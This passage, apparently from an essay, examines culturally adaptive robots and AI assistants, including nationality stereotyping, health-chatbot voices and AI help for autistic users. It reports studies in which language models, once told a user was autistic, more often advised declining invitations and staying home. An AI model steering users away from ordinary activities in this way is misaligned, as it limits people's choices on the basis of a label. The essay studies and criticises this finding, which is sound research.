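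A trial would have to be several times the size of CARESSES to show whether cultural adaptation helps. Researchers need about 64 people in each group, or 128 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference between two robots. CARESSES recruited about four residents per care home, and at that rate they would need about 32 homes. They would need even more to test whether the effect differs between cultures, or to add a third robot with one fixed set of manners, a comparison that CARESSES left out.

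## Does cultural adaptation turn into stereotyping?

In the CARESSES trial, the adaptive robot might bring up the Second World War with a resident because he was English. Its developers had rated the war as a likely topic for English people, so the robot could raise it before it had any information about him. A typical resident in the trial was a toddler when the war began. He might have liked talking about it, but the subject might also have been painful if, for example, his father had died in the war.

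The developers wrote several sets of cultural knowledge so that the robot wouldn't impose one script on everybody. But a robot with three scripts still assigns one to each user. That script can fit the user as badly as a single script for everybody would, and he may realise that he was given it because of his nationality.

### Culture by passport

*Does Cultural Robotics Need Culture?* (Mansouri and Taylor, 2023) reports that the vast majority of robotics studies on culture equate it with nationality. This nationality proxy turns a vague task into questions an engineer can answer, such as what Italian, German and Japanese users eat for breakfast. It also gives researchers a simple way to make robots more persuasive, as in Wang and colleagues' experiment on hints.

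Ornelas, Smith and Mansouri, in *Redefining culture in cultural robotics*, object that using nationality as a proxy for culture ignores subcultures, hides the nuances within a culture and excludes refugees and stateless people. Most study participants are also students on university campuses, as Mansouri and Taylor point out, so a "national" preference may be a student preference. The proxy can also hide real cultural differences. Torta and colleagues (2014) tried a small humanoid robot with older people in Austria and Israel and found no significant cultural differences, but many of the Israelis had Austrian or German ancestry.

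CARESSES avoided stereotyping better than most projects because residents said which culture they identified with. But its knowledge base used a single "Indian" category for more than a billion people.

Even researchers who know the objections to using nationality as a proxy for culture keep using it. In *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots*, Londoño, Baumann and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that a person's own values can predict behaviour towards robots better than nationality does. Yet they compare 298 caregivers in the US, Mexico and Chile by country of residence and language, and they group Mexico and Chile together as a broader Latin American context. This is defensible for their purpose, because they asked about robots at work and a caregiver's country determines which health system she works in. Using the results to decide how a robot should greet a particular person would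 be much harder to defend.

### Scores for countries

Some roboticists go further and describe each country by a set of scores. The usual ones come from Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist, who developed his framework for international business. It has six dimensions:

- **Power distance:** how far people with little power accept that others have more.
- **Uncertainty avoidance:** how uncomfortable people are with unclear or unfamiliar situations.
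- **Individualism or collectivism:** whether people mainly look after themselves and their close family, or owe loyalty to a larger group.
- **Masculinity or femininity:** whether a society puts more weight on competition and achievement or on caring for others and quality of life.
- **Long-term or short-term orientation:** whether people plan and adapt for the future or give more weight to tradition and the present.
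- **Indulgence or restraint:** how freely people may satisfy their desires.

Mansouri and Taylor describe how Eresha and colleagues used this framework to recommend that a robot stand closer to an "Arab" person than to a German. Germany scores as individualistic and the Middle East as collectivistic, and researchers associate individualism with keeping more distance. The recommended distance therefore depends on a score for the person's nationality or region.

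Critics say that Hofstede's framework promotes stereotypes and assumes that nations are uniform, because it relies on national averages and ignores differences within a country. A pattern across countries also may not hold among individuals within one. Even if people stand further apart in countries with more individualistic averages, it doesn't follow that an individualistic German stands further away than other Germans do.

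The categories can be faulty too. Mansouri and Taylor question treating "Arab", which covers many nationalities, as the same kind of category as "German", which covers one. *Understanding Cultural Preferences for Social Robots*, a survey of German and Arab participants, found that preferences also differed between countries with similar cultural backgrounds. Egyptians were closer to Germans than to people in other Arab countries, so a robot with a single "Arab" setting would have suited them poorly.

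### What an average tells you about one person

Suppose Germans prefer a robot to stand an average of 120 centimetres away and another group prefers an average of 110. In both groups, preferences follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 centimetres. These invented numbers give a medium-sized gap of half a standard deviation.

The halfway point is 115 centimetres. A German who prefers less than that is closer to the other group's average than to the German one. This cut-off is a quarter of a standard deviation below the German average, and about 40% of a bell curve lies below that point. In general, if the averages are d standard deviations apart,

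share of each group nearer the other group's average = Φ(−d/2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x standard deviations from its average.

| Gap between the averages (standard deviations) | Share of each group nearer the other group's average |
| --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 46% |
| 0.5 | 40% |
| 0.8 | 34% |
| 1 | 31% |
| 2 | 16% |

With a medium-sized gap, a robot that chooses between the two distances by nationality picks the better one for 60% of people and the worse one for 40%. That is slightly better than the 50% it would get right by choosing at random, or by using 120 centimetres for everybody if the groups were equally large.

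Cultural differences in what people want from AI can be larger. In Ge and colleagues' survey, culture explained 17% of the variation in how much connection people wanted. If there were two groups of equal size, their averages would differ by about 0.9 standard deviations, and about a third of each group would still be closer to the other group's average.

Errors also add up when a robot sets many things by nationality. If it makes ten such choices, each right for 60% of people independently of the others, all ten will be right for about six people in a thousand. Real preferences tend to go together, so the true figure would be higher, but few people are typical of their group in every respect.

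The calculation applies to preferences that vary by degree, but some manners differ much more sharply between groups. Nearly everyone in Japan takes off their shoes when entering a home, so a robot that assumed this would seldom be wrong.

### Measuring the person's own values

If nationality is a weak guide, a system might do better with the user's own values. *Cultural Values, but not Nationality, Predict Social Inclusion of Robots* (Marchesi, Roselli and Wykowska, 2021) tested this idea with 57 English and 58 Chinese participants. Each played an online ball game with two computer-controlled players, a man called Davide and the humanoid robot iCub. Each time participants got the ball, they had half a second to choose whom to throw it to. Before the game, they had filled in a 26-question survey of cultural values that included collectivism, meaning loyalty to one's group, sensitivity to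 its influence and a liking for harmony.

More collectivistic people threw the ball to the robot more often, whichever country they came from, but the effect was small. Each extra point on the collectivism scale raised the odds of choosing the robot by about 16%, which would take someone from 50% of throws to about 54%.

The title also claims too much, because nationality did matter on two other measures. Chinese participants who attributed more of a mind to robots threw the ball to iCub less often, but English participants did not show this pattern. Chinese participants also saw less closeness between the man and the robot than English participants did. The data are also messy. Marchesi and colleagues discarded 43% of the throws because people had pressed the key within a tenth of a second, too fast to be reacting to the signal. They don't mention correcting for each person making many throws,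 and without that correction the result would look more certain than it is.

Throwing a ball to a picture of a robot is also weak evidence of how someone wants a robot to behave. The experiment does give designers a reason not to treat two English users as interchangeable. But replacing nationality with a collectivism score would not help much, since people's choices varied only slightly with the score, and few care-home residents would want to answer 26 questions before using a robot.

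### Why keep the concept at all?

Mansouri and Taylor nevertheless want to keep the concept of culture in robotics. They argue that it is fragmented, a term from the philosophy of science for a concept that has several definitions, with different ones useful for different purposes within the same field. Their simplest example is hardness. Engineers measure the hardness of a metal by how deep a dent a known pressure leaves. Rubber springs back, so this test would make it seem harder than metal. Engineers therefore measure rubber's hardness in another way, but they still use the concept.

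The first condition is easy to meet, since Baldwin and colleagues, whose survey Mansouri and Taylor use, collected over 300 definitions of culture. For the second, Mansouri and Taylor compare different jobs. Treating culture as a pattern of behaviour can help a robot that gives directions in a shopping centre or serves food in a restaurant, because the meeting is short and the robot has little other information about the person. A robot on an assembly line may work with the same people for years, so seeing culture as a process is more useful there. A worker might start putting parts near the robot's left arm because the right one is holding a tool, and the robot would need to adjust as such habits form.

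By this reasoning, a care robot needs more than one definition. A general pattern may help in the first hour with a new resident, but by the third month the robot and the resident will have routines that aren't in any country's guidelines.

Bicchieri's analysis suggests that it wouldn't be enough for engineers to treat the assembly-line habits as personalisation, drop the word "culture" and record what each user likes. Norms depend on what other people do and expect, so a profile of one person leaves out part of what the system needs. For example, an assistant could have a perfect record of Navid's preferences and still send his great-aunt the wrong message.

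Short meetings pose a more serious difficulty. A general pattern is most useful in them because the robot has no other information about the person, but the robot also has little chance to detect that the pattern doesn't fit.

### Culture as a first guess

The Genoa engineers who led CARESSES have replied that cultural knowledge need not become a stereotype. They treat culture as a shortcut for when a robot has little information and little time. They argue that the robot gains a slight advantage by first suggesting something widespread in the user's culture, as long as it adjusts when the user's answers show a different preference. In their view, cultural knowledge becomes a bias when the robot applies it rigidly. They are defending their own design, and they acknowledge that researchers still have to test whether cultural knowledge helps a robot adapt to someone faster.

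They illustrate the idea with a passage from Umberto Eco's novel *The Name of the Rose*. From far away you see only a body, from nearer an animal, then a horse, and finally the particular horse Brunellus. The critics worry that a generalisation such as "English people like to talk about the war" may be false of the resident from the start. The comparison leaves this out, because every description of Brunellus is true and each new one only adds detail.

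Whether the heuristic is harmless therefore depends on how reliably the robot detects its mistakes. CARESSES updated its guesses from users' answers, which catches a wrong guess much better when the user declines a suggestion than when he accepts it to be polite. If a resident politely agrees to talk about the war, for example, the robot records that he likes the subject, as the stereotype predicted, and may raise it again.

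Errors in the other direction are even harder to catch. A robot that starts with the most likely topics might not mention bridge to an Indian woman for weeks, and if she loved the game, she would have to bring it up herself. The robot's records would contain no sign of a mistake, because nobody had given a wrong answer.

The cost of a wrong opening matters as well. Suppose a robot can either act on its guess or ask first. The guess is right with probability p, a wrong opening costs the user W, and a question costs Q and always gets a true answer. Acting on the guess is better on average if

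(1 − p) × W < Q

With p at 0.6, as in the example of the two distances, the robot should guess only if a wrong opening is less than 2.5 times as bad as asking a question. At 0.7, the top of the CARESSES scale, the limit is about 3.3 times. Suggesting the wrong film is hardly worse than asking an unnecessary question, so the robot can guess. Raising the war with a man who lost his father in it could be many times worse, so the robot would do better to ask what he would like to talk about, or wait for him to mention the war.

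Asking still requires some cultural guesses, because questions have social rules too. For this reason, Bruno and colleagues had their robot avoid direct questions with Mrs Yamada. A designer who wants the robot to ask first still has to decide how it should ask someone it has never met.

### When a familiar voice gives bad advice

A cultural cue can do harm even when it fits the user very well. In *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2026) studied 61 community health workers in rural Rajasthan, India. These workers, called ASHAs, are local women who advise families on matters such as vaccination and childbirth. They often have limited training, and expert advice can be slow to reach them.

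Wadhwa and colleagues showed ASHAs mock-ups of four WhatsApp chatbots that presented the same health information differently. Asked when to give the BCG vaccine, which protects against tuberculosis, the neutral version just gave the answer. Another said that 84% of ASHAs in the area gave the vaccine at birth. A third attributed the advice to Radhika, a fellow ASHA nearby, and a fourth cited the health department's guidelines.

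The workers first compared the chatbots in pairs and chose the one they preferred. Each then saw four pieces of advice, some correct and some wrong, and said whether she would follow them. The table's advice counts are calculated from the percentages that Wadhwa and colleagues report, with clear and contested questions combined.

| Voice | Preferred | Correct advice followed | Wrong advice followed |
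| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral | 22 of 61 | 21 of 25 | 18 of 33 |
| What most ASHAs do | 36 of 61 | 23 of 29 | 20 of 29 |
| A fellow ASHA's story | 53 of 61 | 24 of 28 | 34 of 36 |
| Health department | 11 of 61 | 35 of 39 | 2 of 25 |

The workers liked the fellow ASHA's voice best by a wide margin and followed nearly all of its wrong advice. They liked the health department's voice least, but they rejected almost all of its wrong advice and followed its correct advice at least as often as the other voices'. A developer who measured only satisfaction would have chosen the fellow ASHA's voice, which was the most dangerous version.

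The interviews help explain the preference. Many ASHAs ask a colleague before they ask a supervisor, and one described a supervisor scolding her in front of 15 others over a typing error. Wadhwa et al. argue that trusting peers usually serves these women well, because colleagues know what is feasible in their villages. A chatbot that imitates a colleague benefits from this trust but isn't accountable the way a colleague is.

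They think the official voice worked because its formality made people stop and compare the advice with their training. The voices may also have changed what the workers were judging. In one scenario, a mother wants to give birth in a clinic but her family resists, and the wrong advice is to stop trying to persuade them. Workers could easily believe that a colleague once gave up, but they would find it harder to believe that the health department tells ASHAs to give up, because they know from their training that it says the opposite. If this explains part of the result, an official voice would protect people less on subjects where they don't already know the official position.

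The study shows that the cue people like best can be the one that most weakens their judgement. That isn't evidence that a chatbot should avoid cultural cues, because the health department is also a cultural cue, one that draws on respect for institutions, and it did far better than the neutral voice.

The difference between 34 of 36 and 2 of 25 is too large to be due to chance, even with a small sample. But the workers saw pictures of single answers and only said what they would do. About half of the advice was wrong, far more than anyone would accept from a real product. People who use such a chatbot for months might learn to distrust its stories or grow more attached to them.

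Even these women, who do the same job in the same region, differed. One new worker found the department's guidelines easier to follow because she didn't yet know the other ASHAs. But when she was unsure about a contested case, she trusted the advice because she was told another ASHA had followed it. A system that only asked her which voice she preferred would not have learned which one she was likely to follow.

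Wadhwa and colleagues suggest that a chatbot could use the friendly voice while a user is exploring a subject, then switch to the official one and show the guideline when the user is about to act on a dose or a referral. They also propose combining the two, so that Radhika's story comes with a statement that it matches the guidelines. They haven't tested either idea. A real product would also need a story that a real person had told. Radhika was invented for the study, and the researchers told every participant so at the end.

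## When does social assistance press autistic users to conform?

Assistive AI can use a diagnosis, like a nationality, as a shortcut for guessing a user's social norms, but autism differs from nationality in two ways. People within one country, and often within one family, disagree about the norms in question, so a country setting wouldn't help. Many systems for autistic people also teach the majority's script deliberately. For example, a robot that drills children in eye contact is considered successful when they start looking people in the eye.

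The review *Communication in Autistic Adults* compares misunderstandings between autistic and non-autistic people to those between cultures. Many autistic people speak directly and literally, which other autistic people often welcome and non-autistic people sometimes find rude. The comparison is imperfect because autistic children usually grow up among non-autistic people and learn their manners from them. They may know the majority's social script well and still find it exhausting to perform.

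### Masking and its costs

Masking, which many researchers call camouflaging, means hiding or suppressing autistic traits to appear non-autistic. Someone might force eye contact, rehearse small talk, or rewrite a text message until it sounds warm enough.

Autistic people who mask often say that it harms them. *The relationship between autistic camouflaging and mental health*, a review, lists anxiety, depression, burnout and stress among the reported effects. In *The relationship between camouflaging and mental health*, a survey of autistic adults, scores for masking and for mental health difficulties had a correlation of 0.45, so they share about a fifth of their variation.

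It is much less clear that masking causes the difficulties. The review also found that poor mental health leads people to mask, and some participants blamed their social difficulties rather than masking. *Is social camouflaging associated with anxiety and depression in autistic adults?* found that masking predicted symptoms only slightly better than autistic traits and age did alone. Many of the studies surveyed people once, online, and relied on their own word that they were autistic, as *The Relationship Between Camouflaging and Lifetime Depression* points out. The evidence is enough to make a designer careful about encouraging masking all day, but it doesn't show that a person who masks for a one-hour job interview will be worse off.

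### Misunderstanding in both directions

Psychologists long attributed autistic people's social difficulties to deficits in autistic people, the view that Elmadagli and Renoux criticise. In 2012, the sociologist Damian Milton proposed a different explanation, the double empathy problem. *The social self* quotes his description of a breakdown in mutual understanding that is "a problem for both parties to contend with". This breakdown can happen between any two people but is more likely when their dispositions differ greatly. On this view, a non-autistic manager who can't tell what an autistic employee means has a social difficulty too.

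According to *Do you feel me?*, Milton started from his own experience and limited data, and experiments came later. In the best-known one, 72 participants passed a story from person to person in chains, and chains that mixed autistic and non-autistic people lost more details than chains of either group alone. Crompton, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people*, repeated the experiment with 311 people at three sites and found no such difference. Their statistical comparison clearly favoured the simpler account, in which the type of chain doesn't matter. The non-autistic chains reported the best rapport, and rapport improved when people knew each other's diagnosis.

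Autistic and non-autistic people may exchange plain information about as well as anyone else, but retelling a story hardly involves the norms that cause trouble in offices and friendships, such as how bluntly to disagree. Crompton and colleagues also cite studies in which non-autistic people quickly formed negative impressions of autistic people and were then more reluctant to deal with them. If part of the problem is how other people judge an autistic speaker, training only the speaker does not address that part.

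### Robots that teach the majority's manners

Most research on robots for autistic people expects only the autistic person to adapt. Naba Rizvi, a computer scientist who identifies as autistic, and her colleagues searched the main robotics and human-computer interaction venues and reviewed 142 papers on such robots from 2016 to 2022. Three of the researchers coded each paper for the robot's purpose and who had a say in it. Rizvi (2025), in *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI*, reports that about 86% of the papers concerned treatment or diagnosis and left autistic people to do the adapting. Humanoid robots mostly acted as mentors. Only about 14% of the studies used robots that don't look human, although earlier research had found that autistic children prefer these.

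In the review's most quoted figure, Rizvi reports that nearly 90% of the 142 papers included no input from autistic people in the design process. In 17.7% of the papers, autistic people had no say at any stage. UC San Diego Today's *Computer Science Researchers Are Getting it Wrong* says instead that nearly 90% of the researchers "didn't bother to ask autistic people if they need the technologies". That is a different claim, because a team can ask people what they need and then design without them, or involve them in the design without asking what they need. The papers also include surveys and editorials, which may not have involved any design. Even so, the figure shows that the field rarely lets its users shape the product.

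Any robot for therapy or skills training was coded as an attempt to make autistic people adapt. That description fits a robot that trains a child to make eye contact because a therapist wants it. It fits less well when an autistic adult asks to practise for job interviews, and Rizvi notes that autistic adults have expressed interest in developing social skills. But the field has done little for them, since about 86% of the studies included no adults.

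*Love, Joy, and Autism Robots* (Hundt, Ohlson and colleagues, 2024) compares 12 reviews of research on autism robots, all published since 2020, with a survey in which autistic people in Scotland ranked 25 research topics. Mental health and well-being ranked first, while treatments and interventions, the main subject of the robot research, ranked 24th. The robots most often taught eye contact, which many autistic people find uncomfortable or even painful. Several reviews claimed that the robots worked, but others criticised the research for weak studies and too few randomised trials.

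To make readers feel the problem, Hundt and colleagues imagined a robot to cure "neurotypical spectrum disorder", whose symptoms include a repetitive need for small talk. They then decided not to design it because it might hurt people, and invited other roboticists to consider stopping too.

The ranking is weaker evidence than it looks, though. People in Scotland who answer a survey can't represent autistic children or people who need a great deal of daily support. The category that came 24th combined social skills training with very different approaches, including behavioural therapies that many autistic people strongly oppose. And someone can rank a topic low as a research priority and still want help with it themselves.

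### What a model advises once it knows

Many autistic people tell chatbots about their autism in the hope of better advice. In *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026) tested how this disclosure changes the advice. They turned 12 stereotypes about autistic people into everyday dilemmas with two options, such as whether to join colleagues for drinks after a tiring day. Six language models answered each dilemma repeatedly, with and without a statement that the user was autistic, for a total of 345,000 answers.

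Telling the models that a user was autistic made their advice more cautious. They more often advised users to decline invitations, avoid confrontations, stick with what they knew and stay home instead of going on a date. Claude 3.5 Haiku changed the most, advising users to decline invitations 74.4% of the time when it was told about the autism and 15.5% when it wasn't. Across the six models, such advice became about 2.4 times as common.

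The advice from these models was to stay away rather than to act normal. That can suit the majority just as well, because the colleagues' evening goes on as before and nobody has to adapt.

Some change in the advice for autistic users may be right, since an evening in a noisy bar may well be harder for an autistic person. Wohn and colleagues showed examples to 11 autistic adults, who disagreed about them. One was glad not to be "pushed into something that would lead to burnout". Another was furious that a model had discouraged a user from asking someone out. A third, whose remark gave the study its title, felt that a cold answer treated the user like the unemotional alien in *Star Trek*.

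The interviewees judged the models more harshly when they saw charts of how often the advice changed than when they read the models' reasons. One had expected the reasoning to be condescending and was surprised to find concern for the user's comfort. But a real user never sees the chart, only a considerate explanation for staying home one week and another the next.

The models in this test are now old, and real users can ask for more than a choice between A and B. Stereotypes also explain only part of the change. When Wohn and colleagues replaced the diagnosis with a stereotypical trait ("I have poor social skills"), the dilemmas it affected most were often different from those the diagnosis affected most.

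Gupta and Buryi (2026), in *How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context*, tested whether two newer models advise users to mask. They gave the models 24 requests in three ways: with no background, with a profile of a neurodivergent user, and with the profile plus instructions, including one not to advise masking. "Neurodivergent" covers autism, attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), dyslexia and similar conditions. Two language models then scored how far each answer encouraged masking, from 0 to 4.

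| Encouragement to mask (0 to 4) | No background | Profile | Profile and instructions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| GPT-5 (chat version) | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.50 |

The profile alone barely changed these scores, although it made the answers more structured and less hedged. The instructions lowered the scores by 36 to 44%, but this drop largely measures instruction-following, because the judges were scoring the behaviour that the instructions forbade. No neurodivergent person rated the answers.

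One user, whose boss kept telling them to "read the room" in meetings, asked how to force themselves to act more normal. Without background, both models gave practical advice on how to behave in the meeting. With the instructions, both first rejected the goal. One told the user, "You don't need to force yourself to act normal", and offered a way to turn the boss's hint into something concrete. That may be better advice, but it isn't what the user asked for, and the boss still expects the same behavior. A rule against conformity can also be a single script for everyone, and the researchers who wrote this one say they didn't design it with neurodivergent people.

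Gupta and Buryi also suggest that models rarely patronise neurodivergent users, since their judges gave almost no answer a high score for it. But the judges agreed too little for those scores to be reliable. The method would also miss the pattern Wohn and colleagues found, because advice to rest after a long day looks reasonable in any single answer. Finding that pattern requires comparing hundreds of answers with and without the diagnosis.

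### Why people ask for this help

Many autistic people seek help with the majority's social script, for good reasons. The quick negative judgements that Crompton and colleagues describe can lose someone a job or a friendship, and a person who needs the job can't wait for coworkers to become more tolerant.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words*, analysed 3,984 social media posts by people who described themselves as autistic and wrote about using ChatGPT. Users had it soften their blunt drafts and explain other people's ambiguous messages. One poster compared the email he wanted to send a colleague with ChatGPT's version. His said that he had written three times in a week while his own users were furious, and ChatGPT's calmly asked the colleague to take the lead on fixing the problem.

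Some autistic users found that they didn't have to mask with the chatbot, which doesn't take offence at a matter-of-fact reply or tire of the same question. One user told it that he was autistic and overwhelmed at a public pool, and reported that the answer helped. Others used it to avoid burdening the people they loved. In an earlier study by Jang and colleagues, autistic workers preferred a chatbot to their coworkers for similar reasons, including privacy and availability. Specialists who looked at the chatbot's advice worried that it could mislead the workers and that it often assumed a non-autistic point of view.

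One user posted that they had come to run every email through ChatGPT and felt that algorithms were dealing with people in their place, which they called "the ultimate masking". Ma and colleagues don't say how common such experiences are, and people who post about ChatGPT aren't typical of autistic people. But the posts do show that the same function, rewriting a blunt message, can relieve one person and make another feel as if they are disappearing.

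### Translation or correction

*TwIPS* (Haroon and Dogar, 2024) allows a comparison between help that people ask for and help that comes unasked. TwIPS was a prototype messaging app built on GPT-4, a model that has long since been surpassed. It could explain the tone of an incoming message, predict how the recipient would react to a draft, and suggest a softer version. Eight autistic participants used it to chat with an invented friend called Ben. In the first conversation, the app checked every message when the participant pressed "send" and held back blunt ones unless the participant pressed "send" again. In the second, participants could also ask for a check before sending.

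One participant compared the automatic checks to the sword of Damocles. Two others liked them, one because they already ran through a mental checklist before sending anything, and the other because they feared that a button to run the checks would only lead to more overthinking. Seven of the eight participants said they would like to keep using the app's features. On average, the participants liked the explanations of other people's messages best (6.25 out of 7) and the rewriting least (5.13).

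Checking every message can feel like constant criticism, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose someone sends 1,000 messages, of which 50 would upset the recipient. The checker catches 90% of the upsetting messages it checks and wrongly flags 20% of the harmless ones. If it checks only on request, suppose the user asks about 100 messages, including 40 of the 50 upsetting ones.

| | Checks every message | Checks on request |
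| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct warnings | 45 | 36 |
| False alarms | 190 | 12 |
| Upsetting messages missed | 5 | 14 |

About four in five warnings are wrong when the app checks messages automatically, compared with one in four when users request a check from the same checker. But checking only on request lets nine more upsetting messages through, and that number rises for people who can't tell which messages to doubt. One participant thought a message was fine until the app pointed out what was wrong with it. For such a user, automatic checks may be worth the false alarms, at least for a while.

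The checker's warning can also be misguided even when it correctly predicts a reaction. It warned one participant that Ben might find a message dismissive of large groups, and the participant answered that this was "exactly the point". In another draft, the writer asked whether it was really necessary to invite more people. The app rewrote this to ask Ben what he thought and whether to keep the party small or invite everyone. The new version was politer but no longer told Ben that the writer wanted a small party. The participant said that if she accepted all such suggestions, she would end up passive and probably unhappy, because she would never express a preference.

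The same participant described good masking as "more like a translator than a cover". A translator changes the words so that the listener gets the speaker's meaning. The app did this when it explained Ben's sarcasm, but not when it rewrote the party message. The calm work email is somewhere in between, because it kept the demand but, in the part the user quoted, left out that the colleague had ignored three messages.

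A user's request for help is therefore a useful sign of translation, but not proof of it. The person who couldn't send an email without ChatGPT had asked for help every time. It also matters whether the message still says what the user meant, and whether they could send their own version without fear. The direction of the help matters too. TwIPS could soften an autistic person's message, but it had no function to make Ben's messages plainer before he sent them.

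### Training the other side

Haroon and Dogar later joined a larger team to build a tool for non-autistic people. *NeuroBridge* (Haroon, Wigdor and colleagues, 2025) describes a chat with Julia, an AI character who takes words literally and speaks directly. The user types a message, and the program offers three versions of it. If the user picks "Is there a way...?" when they want to know the way, Julia may ask what they mean, and the program explains why the direct version would have worked better. In another exercise, Julia says something blunt, and the program teaches the user not to take it as an insult. A board of autistic advisers reviewed the scenarios.

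After using the tool, all 12 non-autistic participants described autism as a social difference that others need to understand. They answered in a lab straight after the exercise, so we don't know whether they treated autistic colleagues any better afterwards. Some felt defensive when the feedback sounded like instruction, a feeling many autistic people will recognise. Most also considered Julia an accurate portrayal of autism, which Haroon and colleagues take as a warning that people may accept whatever picture of a disability an AI gives them. Someone who learns about autism from Julia might replace one stereotype with a friendlier one, expecting every autistic person to be literal and direct.

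Other aids could show people what an autistic person needs at the moment. *The Role of AAC in Social Communication and Community Engagement* (Frisch, Peters and Vertanen, 2025) describes a five-week online discussion with five autistic adults about communication aids, from picture books to apps that speak. Several of them sometimes lose the ability to speak under stress, and participants wanted a way to show others how well they could communicate at that moment. Such a signal would prompt the listener to adapt, but it works only if the user dares to show it. One participant carried a communication book but was "not brave enough" to use it.

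### Reading emotions from faces

Some aids are meant to tell an autistic user what another person feels by analysing that person's face. They rely on an expression meaning the same thing whoever makes it. The studies of robots' faces had conflicting results on how far this holds across cultures, and human expressions also vary with autism. *Do you feel me?* describes a study in which non-autistic observers were worse at recognising autistic people's expressions than non-autistic people's. A system trained mostly on non-autistic faces could therefore misread its own user. Hiring autistic people to label the training pictures might not solve this, because autistic observers in the study did equally badly with the autistic faces. If a system confidently labels a tired colleague "angry", the mistake may start a quarrel that the user would have avoided by asking.

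The EU's AI Act bans systems that infer emotions from biometric data, such as faces and voices, in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. One reason its preamble gives is that emotional expression varies across cultures and situations, and even within one person. In other settings, the Act classes such systems as high-risk. Lawmakers mainly had employers and schools in mind, and the text doesn't make clear whether emotion-reading glasses that an autistic employee chooses to wear would count as medical. An app like TwIPS falls outside the ban because it works from written words.

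Hundt and colleagues praise how a team led by Andrew Begel ended its work on AI that recognises emotions for autistic adults. The researchers stopped the experiment after autistic people told them what they disliked about it.

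## What is wrong with imposing one script if the help works?

Most people who tried TwIPS wanted to keep using it. If a system understands its users and gets them what they want, complaints about misreading and poor service don't apply. It may still teach everyone the same manners, but it isn't obvious what is wrong with that.

Suppose Mrs Yamada, a character the CARESSES team invented, has always thought that a good carer notices pain before anyone mentions it. She moves into a care home where a robot fetches a nurse only when a resident asks plainly, and gently coaches residents who don't. Within a month she is asking plainly. Nurses treat her pain an hour sooner than when they had to notice it themselves, and she tells the manager she is satisfied.

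Nobody has lost anything if pain relief is all that matters, but she has lost something if it also matters that a person notices without being asked.

### Several values and no common scale

The political philosopher Isaiah Berlin, in *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), attacked the belief that all genuine values must fit together in the end. He held that people have many ultimate aims, that some of these conflict, and that no single scale measures them all. He pointed to ordinary experience, where justice can conflict with generosity and public loyalties with private ones. He wrote that someone who grades all values on one scale treats a moral decision as something "a slide rule could, in principle, perform".

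This is value pluralism, the view that there are several genuine values which can conflict and cannot all be reduced to one. The opposing view is monism. A monist can agree that friendship, knowledge and prompt painkillers are all valuable, but holds that each is valuable only because it contributes to one basic good, such as well-being. According to the philosopher Blum, monism was the main view for most of the history of philosophy but has only a few defenders now.

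If monism is true, the care home could use a good enough measure of well-being to tell which robot is better, and Mrs Yamada's loss would be part of the total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) gives an argument against monism from regret. Someone who swaps five pounds for ten has nothing to regret, but people can reasonably regret what they gave up even when they chose rightly, which makes sense if they gave up a different kind of good from the one they gained. A monist can answer that "well-being" covers both kinds of good, but the word may then be only a label for a group of separate goods.

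Pluralists often add that some values are incommensurable. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, defines this as lacking a common measure and warns that philosophers have used the word for "a jumble of loosely related ideas". In the sense used by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, two options are incommensurable if neither is better and they aren't equally good either. The standard example, from the philosopher Joseph Raz, is a choice between a career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. The same reasoning applies to robots:

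1. For Mrs Yamada, a robot that answers plain requests is neither better nor worse than one that watches for signs of discomfort.
2. A plain-request robot that is a minute faster is better than the original plain-request robot.
3. The faster robot is still not better than the watchful one.
4. So the original plain-request robot is not better than the watchful one, worse than it, or equal to it.

If the two had been equal, the extra minute would have made the faster robot the better choice, which premise 3 denies.

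Some philosophers reply that one robot really is better and we just can't tell which. Others think that "better" is a vague word, like "bald", with borderline cases. Chang argues that the options are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal that still allows a rational choice. The reward models used to train assistants can't represent parity because they give every reply one number. Any two replies are therefore either ranked or exactly tied, and the smallest improvement breaks a tie. Training can then widen the gap, even when raters are almost evenly split.

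Incommensurability does not make either robot a mistake. *Incommensurability and healthcare priority setting* argues that the more incommensurability decision makers accept, the more options they can initially justify. The designer of the plain-request robot may have chosen well, but can't tell residents who prefer the other robot that their preference is wrong.

Berlin thought people value the freedom to choose so highly because their aims conflict. But he did not think freedom should always come first, and weighed it against equality, justice, happiness, security and public order. Pluralism therefore gives the home a reason to let Mrs Yamada choose, though safety or cost could outweigh it. A monist could also let her choose, reasoning that she knows best what makes her happy.

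### Pluralism, relativism and plain disagreement

Cultural relativism is the view that what is right depends on the culture judging it. Designers who want to respect other cultures can easily slip into this view. Isaiah Berlin rejected it in a section of his last essay, published as *Isaiah Berlin on pluralism* (1998). He denied that preferring kindness or concentration camps is a matter of taste, like whether to take milk in coffee. He thought there were a finite number of human values ("let us say 74, or perhaps 122, or 26"), and that anyone with enough imagination can understand why another person pursues a value they don't share.

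The hungry guest in the earlier example is at an Indian dinner, where guests customarily wait for the host. A relativist designer would have the assistant look up the relevant culture and tell him to wait. On this view, an Indian who objects to the custom is wrong. The designer also still has to decide whether the customs of India, the city or the family count. A pluralist would see good in both honouring the host and enjoying the meal. The assistant could explain what the guest gives up either way and leave the decision to him.

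Disagreement alone doesn't support either approach, because one side may simply be mistaken. If two health workers in Rajasthan disagree about when to give the BCG vaccine, there may still be only one right answer, and a chatbot that confirmed whichever date each favoured would be dangerous. A designer therefore has to find out whether users differ in their values or in their factual beliefs.

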